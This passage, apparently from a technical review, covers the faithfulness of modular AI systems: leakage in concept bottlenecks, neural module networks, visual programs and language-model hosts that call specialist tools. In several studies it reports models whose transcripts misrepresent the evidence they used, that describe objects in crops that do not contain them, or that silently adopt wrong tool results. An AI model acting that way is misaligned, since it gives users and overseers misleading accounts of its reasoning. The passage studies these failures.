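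Havasi and colleagues traced part of the remaining loss to specialists that predict each concept separately. Such a specialist can give substantial probabilities to both "fur" and "scales" for an unclear image, and some of the sampled lists will then describe an impossible animal. The specialist in the last row of the table predicts the concepts one after another, taking its earlier predictions into account. This nearly closed the gap, but by the researchers' approximate timings it took a little over twice as long to train on the birds as the ordinary hard model. On a second task, predicting a warning score from hospital patients' vital signs, the same change raised the hard model's accuracy from 46.6% to 48.5%, just above the best soft model.

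The hard models also improved when a program replaced predicted concepts with true ones, as did the soft independent model. The soft sequential and joint models quickly got worse, because each correction erased some of the information encoded in the soft values. Koh and colleagues had found that corrections helped their joint bird model, so the outcome evidently depends on how the model is trained and how the corrected value enters the host.

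Hard messages can also leak information. In the experiment with random planes, 100 meaningless yes-or-no labels were enough to identify even digits 78% of the time. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that irrelevant concepts can carry unintended information in hard form. The number of labels therefore matters as well as their type. De Fauw and colleagues' tissue map sends only one class for each point, but it has about 4.5 million points. A consistent quirk in how the specialist labels them could in principle give the host information that no tissue name covers.

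Independent training is a different precaution, in which the host learns only from true concepts. The message can stay soft, so its decimals still carry extra information across the interface, but the host has not been trained to use it. This reduces accuracy, and the loss is much larger when the list of concepts is incomplete.

### A separate channel for what the concepts miss

If the concepts leave out something the answer depends on, a developer can give the missing information its own route so that the named numbers don't have to carry it. Adding an unnamed number to the message isn't enough. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task in which the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, and named only two of them. Under joint training, each named number also predicted the third quantity, scoring about 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.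 Adding an unnamed third number only lowered this to between 0.68 and 0.69, and the unnamed number didn't reliably represent the missing quantity. Forcing the numbers to be uncorrelated also failed in another of their experiments, because two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

Havasi and colleagues separated the routes more strictly. Their side channel for birds consists of 100 unnamed yes-or-no values. During training, the host receives the true named concepts and the specialist's unnamed values, so training does not reward the specialist for encoding the species in its named reports. When they withheld some concepts, the side channel restored accuracy to the level of a leaky joint model. Corrections to the named concepts remained effective, although on birds they helped less when the program had corrected only one or two groups of attributes.

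The cost is readability, since the unnamed values may mean nothing to a person. But a user can at least find out how much they matter. Havasi and colleagues trained a small extra network to estimate the unnamed values from the named concepts alone. Substituting its estimates gives the answer the system would reach without any private information from the image. Comparing accuracy with and without the substitution gives an estimate of the completeness of the concept list:

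C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Here x is the input, and C is the share of the available information about the answer that the true concepts contain. For example, photographs might identify each of four equally common species, while the concepts only divide the species into two pairs. Identifying the species takes two bits of information and the concepts provide one, so C is 0.5. C is 1 when the concepts contain everything relevant in the image.

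### Measuring leakage

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for real images, so researchers estimate them. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts, and a second to predict it from the true concepts and the message together. The difference between their average errors estimates the leakage in the formula above. On artificial data with 30 planted levels of leakage, the estimates generally rose and fell with the true level. But they varied greatly with the type of classifier, and some were negative, which true leakage cannot be. A classifier weaker than the host may also miss a code that the host can use. In a preliminary test on trained joint bottlenecks, leakage fell as λ rose, as the calculation for the two birds predicts.

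Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate by I(y; x | c), the information about the answer that the input contains and the concepts lack, to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. The two-bird code would score 1 because it transmits the whole missing bit.

The formula cannot detect leakage when the list of concepts is complete. The true bird attributes in Havasi and colleagues' data already identify the species, so no message can add anything to them and the leakage is zero by definition, even for the joint model that almost never reported a correct list. To detect leakage in such a case, one has to check each concept separately, for example by testing whether the reported wing colour carries more information about the species than the true wing colour does.

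*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied a score of this kind to four designs, using one training run each. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs that represent each concept with richer, less constrained values scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't show whether the host uses the message. The score is also what a report adds to the true value minus what it loses, so an inaccurate report that leaks can score zero.

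Some developers now build such measures into training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds the square of a per-concept leakage score to the training error, which penalises reports that carry too little information as well as those that carry too much. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises the information that reports retain about the input while preserving what they contain about the answer. It found much less leakage and higher accuracy across six types of bottleneck and three image datasets. It also found that leakage damages the host's use of concepts far more than the specialist's detection of them, which is why high concept accuracy is little reassurance. A code for the species could in principle survive this second penalty, because it takes up few bits, all about the answer.

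### Whether some leakage is harmless

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects to efforts to eliminate leakage, because most real concept lists are incomplete and a model restricted to them may be too inaccurate to use. With only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, an independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A hybrid that added 500 unnamed numbers to the 22 concepts identified 73.3% and detected the concepts about as well.

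Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the unnamed part supplies the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and if each concept's own contribution stays in the number that a person changes when correcting it. To encourage both, training also penalises the error that the host makes when it receives the true value of every named concept. Hybrids this large barely responded to corrections without this extra term, but responded well with it. The hybrid's host also weighted the concepts in much the same way as the independent model's host. Of the five largest weights for each species, the two models shared 4.3 on average, compared with 4.5 for two independent models that differed only in their random starting points.

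This is good evidence that a leaky host can still use its concepts sensibly. But the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy presumably came from information outside the list of 22 concepts, and the list doesn't show a user when the other 500 numbers determined the outcome. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a strict bottleneck with the same incomplete list explains no more of the world and makes more mistakes. That is a fair reply for someone who wants an accurate system with a partial explanation, but it doesn't help an auditor who must establish that nothing outside the list affected a decision.

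Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) have since challenged the claim about corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They point out that a busy user will correct only a few concepts, and they prove that a correction can increase the error by any amount, even when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes. This can happen because a correction changes the named value but leaves the unnamed part as it was. That combination may never have occurred in the host's training, and the two conditions don't limit how the host responds to it.

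Verghese and colleagues then trained hybrids on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error, but in 91.2% of the orders the error was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for any single correction that increases the error reduced this share to 51.4% and cut the average size of the worst increase by 93%. Accuracy in identifying species stayed at about 78% throughout. Such increases were more common when the concept set left out more of what determines the species.

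The case for tolerating leakage is therefore strongest when the extra information has its own channel, the developer has tested partial corrections, and the user needs only a partial explanation. Leakage that is low on average can still be unsafe for some decisions. An average of 0.05 bits could mean a trace of extra information in every case, or a full bit in one case out of twenty, where it alone settles a yes-or-no answer. With a side channel like Havasi and colleagues', a user can check any one case by running the system with and without the unnamed values to see whether the answer changes.

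## Networks assembled from modules for each question

A concept bottleneck predicts the same list of quantities for every input. That works for grading knee X-rays, but a system that answers questions in ordinary language needs different information for each question. Neural module networks, which the Berkeley team chose for DARPA's programme, are assembled from reusable parts to suit each question. A person can read the layout as a plan for reaching the answer and inspect what each part passes to the next.

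### From a question to a network

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, introduced the design for questions about images. A standard grammar parser reduces the question to its core, and fixed rules turn that core into a layout of modules. An `attend` module takes the image and outputs a heat map, with high values wherever it detects a particular thing. Other modules shift a heat map, merge two of them, or turn one into an answer. "Is there a red shape above a circle?" becomes

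`measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))`

One heat map marks the red shapes and another marks the circles. The `re-attend[above]` module shifts the circle map upwards, `combine[and]` keeps the places where the shifted map overlaps the red-shape map, and `measure[is]` outputs "yes" if anything is left.

The names are only labels, because all the modules learn together from final answers alone. Before training, `attend[red]` is no better at detecting red than any other module. Andreas and colleagues expected it to learn to detect red because every question that mentions red uses it. They saw the expected heat maps in example outputs and concluded that joint training had taught each module its intended function, but they did not measure this.

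Their network correctly answered 90.6% of yes-or-no questions about artificial images of coloured shapes, compared with 65.3% for an ordinary network and 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. It correctly answered 89.7% of the questions that needed six modules, even when the researchers removed all such questions from the training data.

Photographs were harder. The modules alone scored 42.7%, less than the 48.8% of a network that read only the question. The full system scored 54.8% by combining the modules with a similar question reader, which bypasses all the visual modules. The system multiplies the two sets of probabilities and takes the square root, with adjustable weighting. Suppose the question is "What colour is the bear?" and the bear is white. The modules give white a probability of 0.8 and brown 0.2, but the question reader gives brown 0.98 because most bears in the training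 data were brown. With equal weights, brown wins with a probability of about 0.78. The heat maps would show a person that the modules had found the bear, but not why the answer was wrong.

### One question, step by step

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether modules do what their names say. Their main task was to judge whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of images. The sentence "All the dogs are black" becomes

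`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

An existing object detector first proposes boxes around things in the images. The `find` module gives each box a probability of containing a dog, and `filter` multiplies this by a probability that the contents are black. In its simplest form, `count` adds up the resulting probabilities. The numbers below are invented.

| Box | `find[dogs]` | Black? | `filter[black]` |
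|---|---|---|---|
| Black dog | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Brown dog | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Black cushion | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Count | 1.90 | | 0.99 |

There are about two dogs and about one black dog. The counts differ, so `equal` outputs "false", and a reader can see that the brown dog was the reason.

If the question is only how many black dogs there are, the network needs `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`. Swapping the brown dog's two probabilities, so that `find` gives it 0.10 and the test for blackness gives it 0.90, leaves the product at 0.09 and the count at 0.99. But `find[dogs]` now misses a dog, because it does part of the filtering. Training on the final answer cannot correct this, since both versions have the same error.

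Reusing a module across sentences ought to push it toward doing its intended job. The sentence "All the dogs are black" needs a count of all the dogs, and a `find` module that misses brown ones will make that count wrong. Subramanian and colleagues identified two features of their networks that weaken this effect. The vector that represents the word "dogs" also carries information from the rest of the sentence, so `find` can select black dogs in one sentence and all dogs in another. And if `count` is a powerful network with access to the image features, it can identify the right objects itself, whatever `find` outputs. Training then does little to correct the modules that feed into `count`.

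*Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review of such systems, mentions another module network in which one module ended up preparing data for the others instead of doing its intended task. According to the review, simpler modules and extra labels keep each module doing its own task, but simpler modules can learn less and labels cost money.

### Measuring module-wise faithfulness

Subramanian and colleagues call a network module-wise faithful if each module's output is what a person would expect from its name. Earlier researchers had mostly judged this from a few examples, although Hu and others in 2018 had asked people to rate the clarity of the reasoning and to detect failures from module outputs. Subramanian and colleagues had experts draw the boxes that each module should select in 536 examples, then compared these with the boxes to which the module gave a probability above 0.5. Precision P is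 the share of selected boxes that match an expert's box, and recall R is the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. The faithfulness score combines them:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

The `find` module that missed the brown dog has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.67. The researchers supplied the correct program for every sentence, so parsing mistakes do not affect the results. The best attainable average was 0.89 because the object detector sometimes proposed no suitable box.

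| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible count, uses image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count that adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Count that adjusts for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, context hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, modules pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, context hidden and modules pretrained | 68.7% | 0.47 |

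The most accurate module network was by far the least faithful. In one example, its `find` module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but its `count` module still output the correct number, three. Simply adding up the probabilities prevents this but counts an object twice if two boxes overlap on it. The adjusted version, which has fewer than 300 weights and does not receive the image features, learns to discount overlaps and unlikely boxes.

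To hide context from a module, the researchers blanked out the words it was not supposed to use before computing its input. They pretrained on another dataset, with questions such as "Are there any red cars?", and trained `find` and `filter` on labelled boxes as well as on the answers. They then trained the whole network on the main task without box labels, which could have changed what the modules had learned to do. Even so, the two methods together raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by less than a point.

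The average score of 0.47 is only about half of what was attainable, and individual scores varied widely. The score for `find` rose from 0.12 with the flexible counter to 0.52 in the best network. The score for `relocate`, which moves from an object to a related one such as a dog's tongue, fell from 0.27 to 0.21. This module had no pretraining of its own and often has to pick out very small things. Finding dogs, which are common in the data, scored 0.71, while finding safety pins scored 0.05.

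The size of the improvement also depends on the scoring method. Averaging over individual uses of a module instead of over examples gives 0.39 for the flexible counter and 0.55 for the best network. Scoring that does not penalize boxes for only partly overlapping the right object gives 0.25 and 0.62. The best network scores much higher each time, but the figure of 0.11 makes the original failure look more complete than other reasonable measures do.

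### The same problem in text

Subramanian and colleagues also tested module networks that answer questions about a passage, many of which involve numbers. To find the longest touchdown in a football report, the program is `find-max-num(find[touchdown])`. The `find` module should spread its probability over every touchdown in the passage, and `find-max-num` should pick the longest. For each module they measured an error

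I = −Σᵢ ln(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the total probability that the module gives to the words of the i-th correct phrase. With two touchdowns, a module that gives each 0.5 has an error of 1.39. If it gives the longest 0.99 and the other 0.01, it has already done the sorting, and its error is 4.62. The answer may be right in both cases. Lower scores are better, but the lowest possible score depends on the number of phrases, so these figures do not show how close a network is to the best attainable result.

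The table gives the results for 215 questions with hand-labelled module outputs. The answer score measures overlap with the correct answer, with a maximum of 100.

| Network | Answer score | Faithfulness error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with example programs | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| The same, some module outputs supervised | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| The same, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |
| No example programs, can extract answers directly | 63.5 | 9.5 |
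| No example programs, cannot extract answers directly | 60.8 | 6.9 |

Here, supervising the modules' outputs did not reduce accuracy. The researchers used simple rules to work out which numbers and dates two of the modules should select. The error of the general `find` module also fell, from 13.7 to 7.6. Removing the sorting and comparison modules raised the overall error from 6.5 to 8.4, because `find` then had to do the sorting and comparing.

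The last two rows concern a module called `extract-answer`, which picks the answer from the passage without intermediate steps. It lets the system handle questions that no combination of the other modules can express. But a program made up of this module alone doesn't show how the system reached its answer, and whenever the parser chooses such a program, the readable modules get no training on that question. Including the module raised the answer score by 2.7 points but made the other modules less faithful.

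### Whether faithful modules generalise better

On images, Subramanian and colleagues found no sign that a network handles new combinations of modules better when each module does its own job. They tested programs longer than any in the training data, programs with more filters, and programs that combined two modules that had only appeared separately in training, and the least faithful network tended to do best.

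On text they found the opposite. They trained networks on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested them on minimums and "less than". Supervising module outputs raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3. *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (2021) also found that faithfulness and generalisation improved together in a text network. Its method trains the network on pairs of questions that share a step and encourages consistent outputs for that step, so the step needs no labels.

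It is too early to conclude that faithfulness makes no difference to generalisation on images, because the two kinds of test differ in many ways and even the most faithful image modules were still quite unfaithful. But good performance on new combinations is not evidence that the modules perform the tasks they are named after.

### Training each module on its own

Modules trained jointly can adapt to one another, so an obvious remedy is to train them separately. Castillo-Bolado, Guerra-Artal and Hernández-Tejera tried this in *Design and independent training of composable and reusable neural modules* (2021), using a reconstruction of Andreas and colleagues' network for photographs.

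Nobody had labelled the correct heat maps for the module that finds objects, so the researchers attached a small temporary network that turned the module's heat maps into answers, trained the two together, and then discarded the temporary network. They saved the resulting heat maps and trained the later modules on them. The assembled system answered 54.49% of questions correctly, compared with 54.87% for end-to-end training. The temporary network was also useful for testing object-finding modules, because across a selection of them of varying quality, the error measured with it correlated strongly (0.9) with the error of the full system.

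In a further version, they restricted every value in the heat map to between 0 and 1 and had the question reader supply a starting estimate that evidence from the image can override. This addresses the problem with the white bear. Accuracy rose to 56.66%, but they also tried larger training batches and other new settings, so some of the gain may not come from the interface.

A separate experiment on artificial scenes better isolated the effect of the interface between modules. Networks trained on programs of up to five steps made fewer errors on longer programs when their modules exchanged values with a fixed range and meaning. But these networks were trained end to end, so the result is stronger evidence for well-defined interfaces than for separate training.

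Castillo-Bolado and colleagues measured how accurate the answers were, but not whether the heat maps marked the right objects. Their method stops the finding module from adapting to the quirks of the modules after it. But the finding module still learned from answers to whole questions, so it could learn to mark only the black dogs if that was enough to answer the questions. Preventing this requires training the module on its own subtask, as the eye-scan specialist was trained on tissue labels.

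### Programs that call finished models

By 2022, developers could download good models for many visual subtasks, and large language models could write short programs. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) combined the two in a system called VisProg. Given example instructions with matching programs, the language model GPT-3 wrote a program for each new instruction without seeing the image. The program called existing models, such as an object detector, without changing them.

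One question is whether a small truck is to the left or right of some people in helmets. VisProg's program for this question locates the people, crops the part of the image to their left and checks it for a small truck. It answers "left" if it finds one and "right" otherwise. Someone who reads the program can see that it will also answer "right" when there is no truck.

VisProg calls finished models, so it needs no further training. It scored 50.5% on a set of multi-step questions, compared with 47.8% for the question-answering model that it used as one of its parts. On the image-pair task that Subramanian and colleagues used, VisProg scored 62.4%, while a version of the question-answering model fine-tuned on image pairs scored 76.3%.

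The intermediate results helped people find and fix errors. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 examples for each task. On the multi-step questions, the most common cause of failure was a wrong program, which affected 16% of cases. On image pairs, they estimated that a better question-answering model could raise accuracy by up to 24%. After examining failures in labelling people and objects, they reworded the instructions, for example asking for the "most recent CEO of IBM" instead of the "CEO of IBM". This raised the labelling score from 63.7 to 75.7. They did not test how much rewording would have helped someone who could not see the intermediate results.

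In *ViperGPT*, Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) had a language model write ordinary Python code. Asked how many muffins each child in a picture can fairly have, the model writes code that finds eight muffins and two children, divides, and returns four. Surís and colleagues point out that earlier, jointly trained modules were often unfaithful, and say that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction".

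This is true of the steps that run as code. Python does the work of dividing eight by two, and training a detector only to detect things does not push it to take over the division. Because nobody trains the parts together, they cannot learn a private code or shift work between them. This avoids the main failure that Subramanian and colleagues found.

The code does not guarantee that the detector is right. If the detector overlooks a muffin, the code divides seven by two, rounds down and returns three. A user can at least see the count of seven and compare it with the picture. *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (2025) separates such recognition errors from programs that fail to run and programs with faulty logic. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of systems that combine images and code, warns that a valid program can also pass irrelevant evidence through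 steps that look sensible, which is harder to notice. For example, the `find` module in ViperGPT returns pieces of the image, which can include background that affects the next model's output.

### When one module does most of the work

ViperGPT can also call BLIP-2, a general model that can answer questions about images by itself. In *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) investigated how much of ViperGPT's performance came from BLIP-2. ViperGPT's developers had chosen a different set of modules for each benchmark, and with those sets it scored an average of 8.7 points higher than BLIP-2 alone. When Khandelwal and colleagues made all the modules available for every task, it scored an average of 0.8 points lower.

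With BLIP-2 as its only module, ViperGPT kept 95% of its performance on questions with open answers and improved on multiple-choice questions. Without BLIP-2, it kept 84% of its performance on open-answer questions and 87% on multiple-choice questions, so the other modules can often replace it.

Each program still accurately records which models ran and what they returned. But if it passes most of the question to BLIP-2, it is about as informative as `extract-answer` was in the text networks. A program explains more when it divides the question more finely, but the design doesn't require it to divide the question at all. Khandelwal and colleagues note that the answer can even be a fixed phrase that the language model wrote into the code, in which case the image played no part. The program also doesn't show why the language model chose those steps.

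Surís and colleagues checked whether a module matters by replacing its output with an uninformative default, such as the whole image in place of a detected object, and measuring how far accuracy fell. In a task of locating objects from descriptions, the vision models and the Python operations were about equally important. This is good evidence that the programs used their modules on that task, but the result is an average and doesn't show whether they did so in any particular case.

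### Newer systems

Developers have since improved both the programs and the models those programs call. *Transductive Visual Programming* (2025) describes a system that first solves problems with basic tools, then turns recurring patterns in its solutions into new tools. *pySpatial* (2026) uses generated Python programs to answer questions about three-dimensional space. *VisualCoding* (2026) uses labelled examples to refine one program for a family of tasks, then freezes it. If that program returns a valid result, no later model can override it as the final answer.

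*No Labels, No Problem* (2025) trained both the model that writes the programs and the vision models they call, using other models to check their output. Its system, VALOR, scored 63.0% on a set of multi-step questions, compared with 46.9% for VisProg, which used the much larger GPT-4o to write its programs. On questions about three-dimensional scenes, VALOR scored 44.0% and VisProg 17.8%. A readable program therefore no longer means that the models it calls perform poorly, although 44% is still low.

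Training the vision models inside the programs could again make it unclear which model does what. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) describes such training for VisProg, starting with programs that call a vision model once and working up to four calls. With a single call, an error in the answer mostly reflects an error by that model, but with four, training on the answer alone would not specify what each model should do. Developers would therefore need to measure module-wise faithfulness afterwards.

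*Vis2State* (2026) represents the problem as an explicit description that a program can revise and solve. This helps separate failures of perception from failures of reasoning. On one set of visual pattern puzzles, errors in setting up the problem and reasoning about it accounted for 43.6% of failures.

### Models that call tools and still see the image

Other recent systems give more control to a single model that processes the image, calls tools as it reasons, and writes the answer itself. A common tool crops and enlarges part of the image. This tool isn't a specialist model, but the enlarged crop is supposed to be evidence for the answer. The model can answer without using the crop because it still has the whole image.

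In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models cropped the relevant part of an image when answering questions about small objects in large photographs. Only 57% of correct answers from DeepEyes, and 43% from Pixel-Reasoner, involved a crop that contained the object in question. The record of tool calls would therefore have misled a user about the evidence in roughly half of these cases. Hou and colleagues trained their own model, CodeV, with an additional reward for useful crops. According to *FaithEyes* (2026), rewarding tool use alone doesn't work because it increases the number of calls without making their results more helpful.

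Even a correct crop does not ensure that a model uses what the crop shows. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, replaced the crops that the tools returned and checked what each model wrote next. DeepEyes described the object as present in 98.8% of crops that did not contain it, while CodeV described it as absent in 87.9% of crops that did. All three models used the tool on more than 94% of questions, yet access to it raised their accuracy by at most three points.

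Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes' training to see how this came about. The model's accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the share of empty crops in which it reported seeing the object went from 51.7% to 100%. They suspect that too many training questions were answerable from the whole image, so training rewarded the model whether or not it paid attention to the crop. They therefore kept only questions that met the condition

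accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy without it ≥ δ

where δ is a chosen minimum gain. If the correct crop raises accuracy from 40% to 90%, the question is useful for training, and if it raises it from 90% to 91%, it probably isn't. They repeated this check as the model improved, and added a reward for answering easy questions without the tool. The resulting model judged correctly whether the object was present in 94.5% of crops, and its accuracy on the photographs was 90.1%, up from 78.5% for the model they started with. It still receives the whole image, so an accurate description of the crop does not prove that the answer came from it.

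## Specialist models that a language model consults in words

When the host is a language model, a specialist can send it a report in ordinary sentences. The system adds the report to the text the host is processing, where a person can also read it. Neither model needs the other's hidden vectors, so developers can connect models whose weights they can't see. The designs below differ mainly in how much they allow the host to answer without using the report.

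### Sub-questions for existing models

*Text Modular Networks* (Khot and colleagues, 2020) introduced ModularQA, which answers questions about a passage by splitting them into simpler ones. One specialist is a neural network trained on SQuAD, a large collection of questions whose answers are short phrases in a passage. The other is a calculator written in ordinary code. The host language model writes one sub-question at a time, taking the earlier answers into account.

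Suppose a passage mentions that a country's services sector dipped in 2002 and rebounded in 2003, and the question is how many years the sector took to rebound.

| Sub-question | Answered by | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| In which year did the sector rebound? | SQuAD model | 2003 |
| In which year did it start to dip? | SQuAD model | 2002 |
| Difference between 2003 and 2002 | Calculator | 1 |

The SQuAD model can handle only the kind of question it was trained on. If the host sent it a question about how long the slump lasted, no phrase in the passage would contain the answer. Khot and colleagues therefore used the specialists' training data to train the host to generate questions they can answer, without hand-written example decompositions.

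They call the sub-questions and answers a faithful explanation. The design supports this claim well, because the last specialist's answer is the system's answer and the host cannot change it. But the sub-questions and answers don't explain why the SQuAD model answered 2002, because the system treats its specialists as black boxes.

### Specialists that write background passages

A specialist can also supply general background. In *Knowledge Card*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained 25 small language models, each with 1.3 billion weights, on separate bodies of text such as Wikipedia, news and social media. The host was Codex, a model with 175 billion weights, which they used without access to its internals.

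In their "bottom-up" method, every specialist writes passages in response to the question. One filter keeps the passages most similar to the question, and a summariser shortens them. A second filter checks each summary against its original and each passage against retrieved documents, and averages the two results into a factuality score s between 0 and 1. The system then draws passages at random from the highest-scoring ones, choosing passage i with probability

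pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Two candidates that score 0.9 and 0.5 have probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.40. The preference is mild because recent facts may have little support in existing documents. In the alternative "top-down" method, the system prompts the host to indicate whether it needs more information. If the host answers yes, the system either chooses one specialist or has the host choose one from a list, then repeats the prompt.

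The clearest test used the 2022 United States midterm elections, held after Codex's training data ended. Codex alone named the right winner in one of the 88 races where the incumbent was not re-elected. With passages from a specialist trained on election news, it got between 42 and 77 right, depending on the method. Codex had no other source for these results, so this is good evidence that it used the passages. On a broad exam of 57 subjects, where Codex already knew more of the answers, the best method raised accuracy only from 68.3% to 72.8%. On election questions with two options, adding passages by the bottom-up method lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 81.6%.

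A person can read every passage, but a small model wrote each one from its training, with no source document attached. When Feng and colleagues removed the filters one at a time in a test on detecting misinformation, removing the factuality filter hurt performance most. Fluency and relevance are therefore weak evidence that a passage is true.

### Medical models that call specialists

In medicine the host usually receives the image as well. In *VILA-M3*, Nath, Li and colleagues (2024) built a host that processes images and text together, called a vision-language model, and gave it a written list of several existing specialists. To call one, the host outputs a keyword and an argument, for example the name of a segmentation model followed by "hepatic tumor". The system runs the specialist and returns the result as a new message. A segmentation is returned as a coloured overlay on the image,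 with a sentence explaining it. A group of chest X-ray classifiers returns a list of yes-or-no statements about 18 diseases.

The researchers trained the host on conversations that contained such results. They then measured how well it detected diseases, with and without the classifiers' report, in two sets of X-rays. The table gives F₁ scores out of 100, averaged over three diseases in ChestX-ray14 and five in CheXpert.

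| Host size (weights) | ChestX-ray14, without | With | CheXpert, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 48.4 | 51.3 | 57.4 | 60.7 |
| 8 billion | 45.8 | 50.8 | 61.4 | 60.5 |
| 13 billion | 49.9 | 51.2 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| 40 billion | 47.1 | 51.3 | 59.4 | 61.0 |
| Classifiers alone | – | 50.0 | – | 51.5 |

The report helped in seven of the eight comparisons. Every host that received it also did better than the classifiers alone, so the hosts were not simply copying it. Some losses don't show in the averages, though. The smallest host scored 71.8 on fluid in the lungs (oedema) by itself and 63.7 with the report, while the classifiers alone scored 50.5. Two of the three larger hosts also got worse on this condition. A weak report seems to have pulled them away from better judgements of their own.

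When the hosts wrote full radiology reports, the classifiers' findings made almost no difference to the scores. Either the findings added nothing to what the hosts could detect in the image, or the hosts did not use them, and accuracy figures cannot show which.

Newer systems give the specialists more prominent roles. In *EviAgent* (2026), a trained classifier lists the diseases it detects in a chest X-ray, and the host plans all its later steps around that list, including where to look and what to look up. *CXReasonAgent* (2026) draws the relevant measurement on the X-ray when a user asks for evidence. In *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding* (2025), a medical vision-language model picks specialists that suit the task and image, such as one that locates cell nuclei or one that outlines a skin lesion.

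### The transcript as an explanation

These systems leave a transcript of questions, reports and conclusions, and many developers treat it as the explanation. *RadAgent* (2026) makes this case for a system that interprets chest CT scans by calling specialist tools. It attributes the system's greater faithfulness, compared with a conventional chest CT model, to anchoring individual decisions in the evidence provided.

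One strength of the argument is that people can read the specialist's message without decoding it. A doctor can compare a reported tumour with the scan, or delete it from the message and run the host again to see whether the answer changes. If the developers freeze the specialist, it also cannot develop the private code that joint training encourages, though some leakage remains possible when they train the host on the specialist's outputs, as with VILA-M3.

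None of this shows that the decision depended on the message, and the later systems are weaker than ModularQA on this point. Their host models write the final answer themselves and can bypass the message by relying on their own training and, usually, the image. *RadAgent* reports a faithfulness score of only 37.0%, even after improvement.

### Reports that the host ignores

*When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined the errors of four models on four sets of mathematics problems. For every model on every set, at least 15% of the errors occurred when a tool returned the correct result but the model kept to its own incorrect reasoning.

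Reported rates of ignoring evidence are higher for open-ended investigation. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found that language models doing scientific tasks ignored evidence in 68% of their transcripts, and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) found that such systems usually come across the evidence that would settle a diagnosis but often fail to act on it.

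It is hard to tell from the transcript whether the host model ignored a specialist's result. *ToolFailBench* (2026) counts a result as ignored when the final answer omits the value that the tool returned. This catches the most obvious cases but misses those where the host repeats the value and bases its conclusion on something else.

### Reports that the host obeys

The opposite failure can be just as misleading. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) asked five language models 542 factual questions without any tool, then repeated each question with a tool result that they had made correct or incorrect. The tools were simple lookup functions, so the experiment tests how a host handles reports in general.

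The four models trained to follow instructions were small, with seven to nine billion weights. When a model had been right by itself and the tool gave an incorrect result, the model kept its answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. It followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases where it had been wrong and the tool was right. The high agreement with correct tools therefore reflected a general tendency to follow tools. A model with 70 billion weights did slightly better, keeping its correct answer 21% of the time.

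Two people then read 120 responses in which a model had followed an incorrect tool result and found no mention of the disagreement. A user would see a question, a tool result and a matching answer, with no sign that the same model answers correctly without the tool. For two of four model families, a further test showed that the correct answer was still strongly represented inside the model while it wrote the incorrect one.

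In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) tested a specialist neural network that predicts the subject of a research paper from the network of citations around it. The host, a language model with seven billion weights, could request this prediction and, separately, a score that flags papers on which the specialist is likely to be wrong. The host's final answer matched the specialist's prediction about 98% of the time, but matched the answer the host gave without the specialist only 17% to 37% of the time. In 83% of cases, the host requested the prediction without the warning score.

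Agreement between the host and the specialist rose with the host's size, from 60% at 1.5 billion weights to 98% at seven billion. The instructions told the host to consult its tools before answering, which probably encouraged compliance, and all the hosts came from one family of models. Still, a user of this system could explain its decisions simply, and nearly always correctly, by saying that the specialist made them. Any reasoning the host wrote around the prediction would add little to that explanation.

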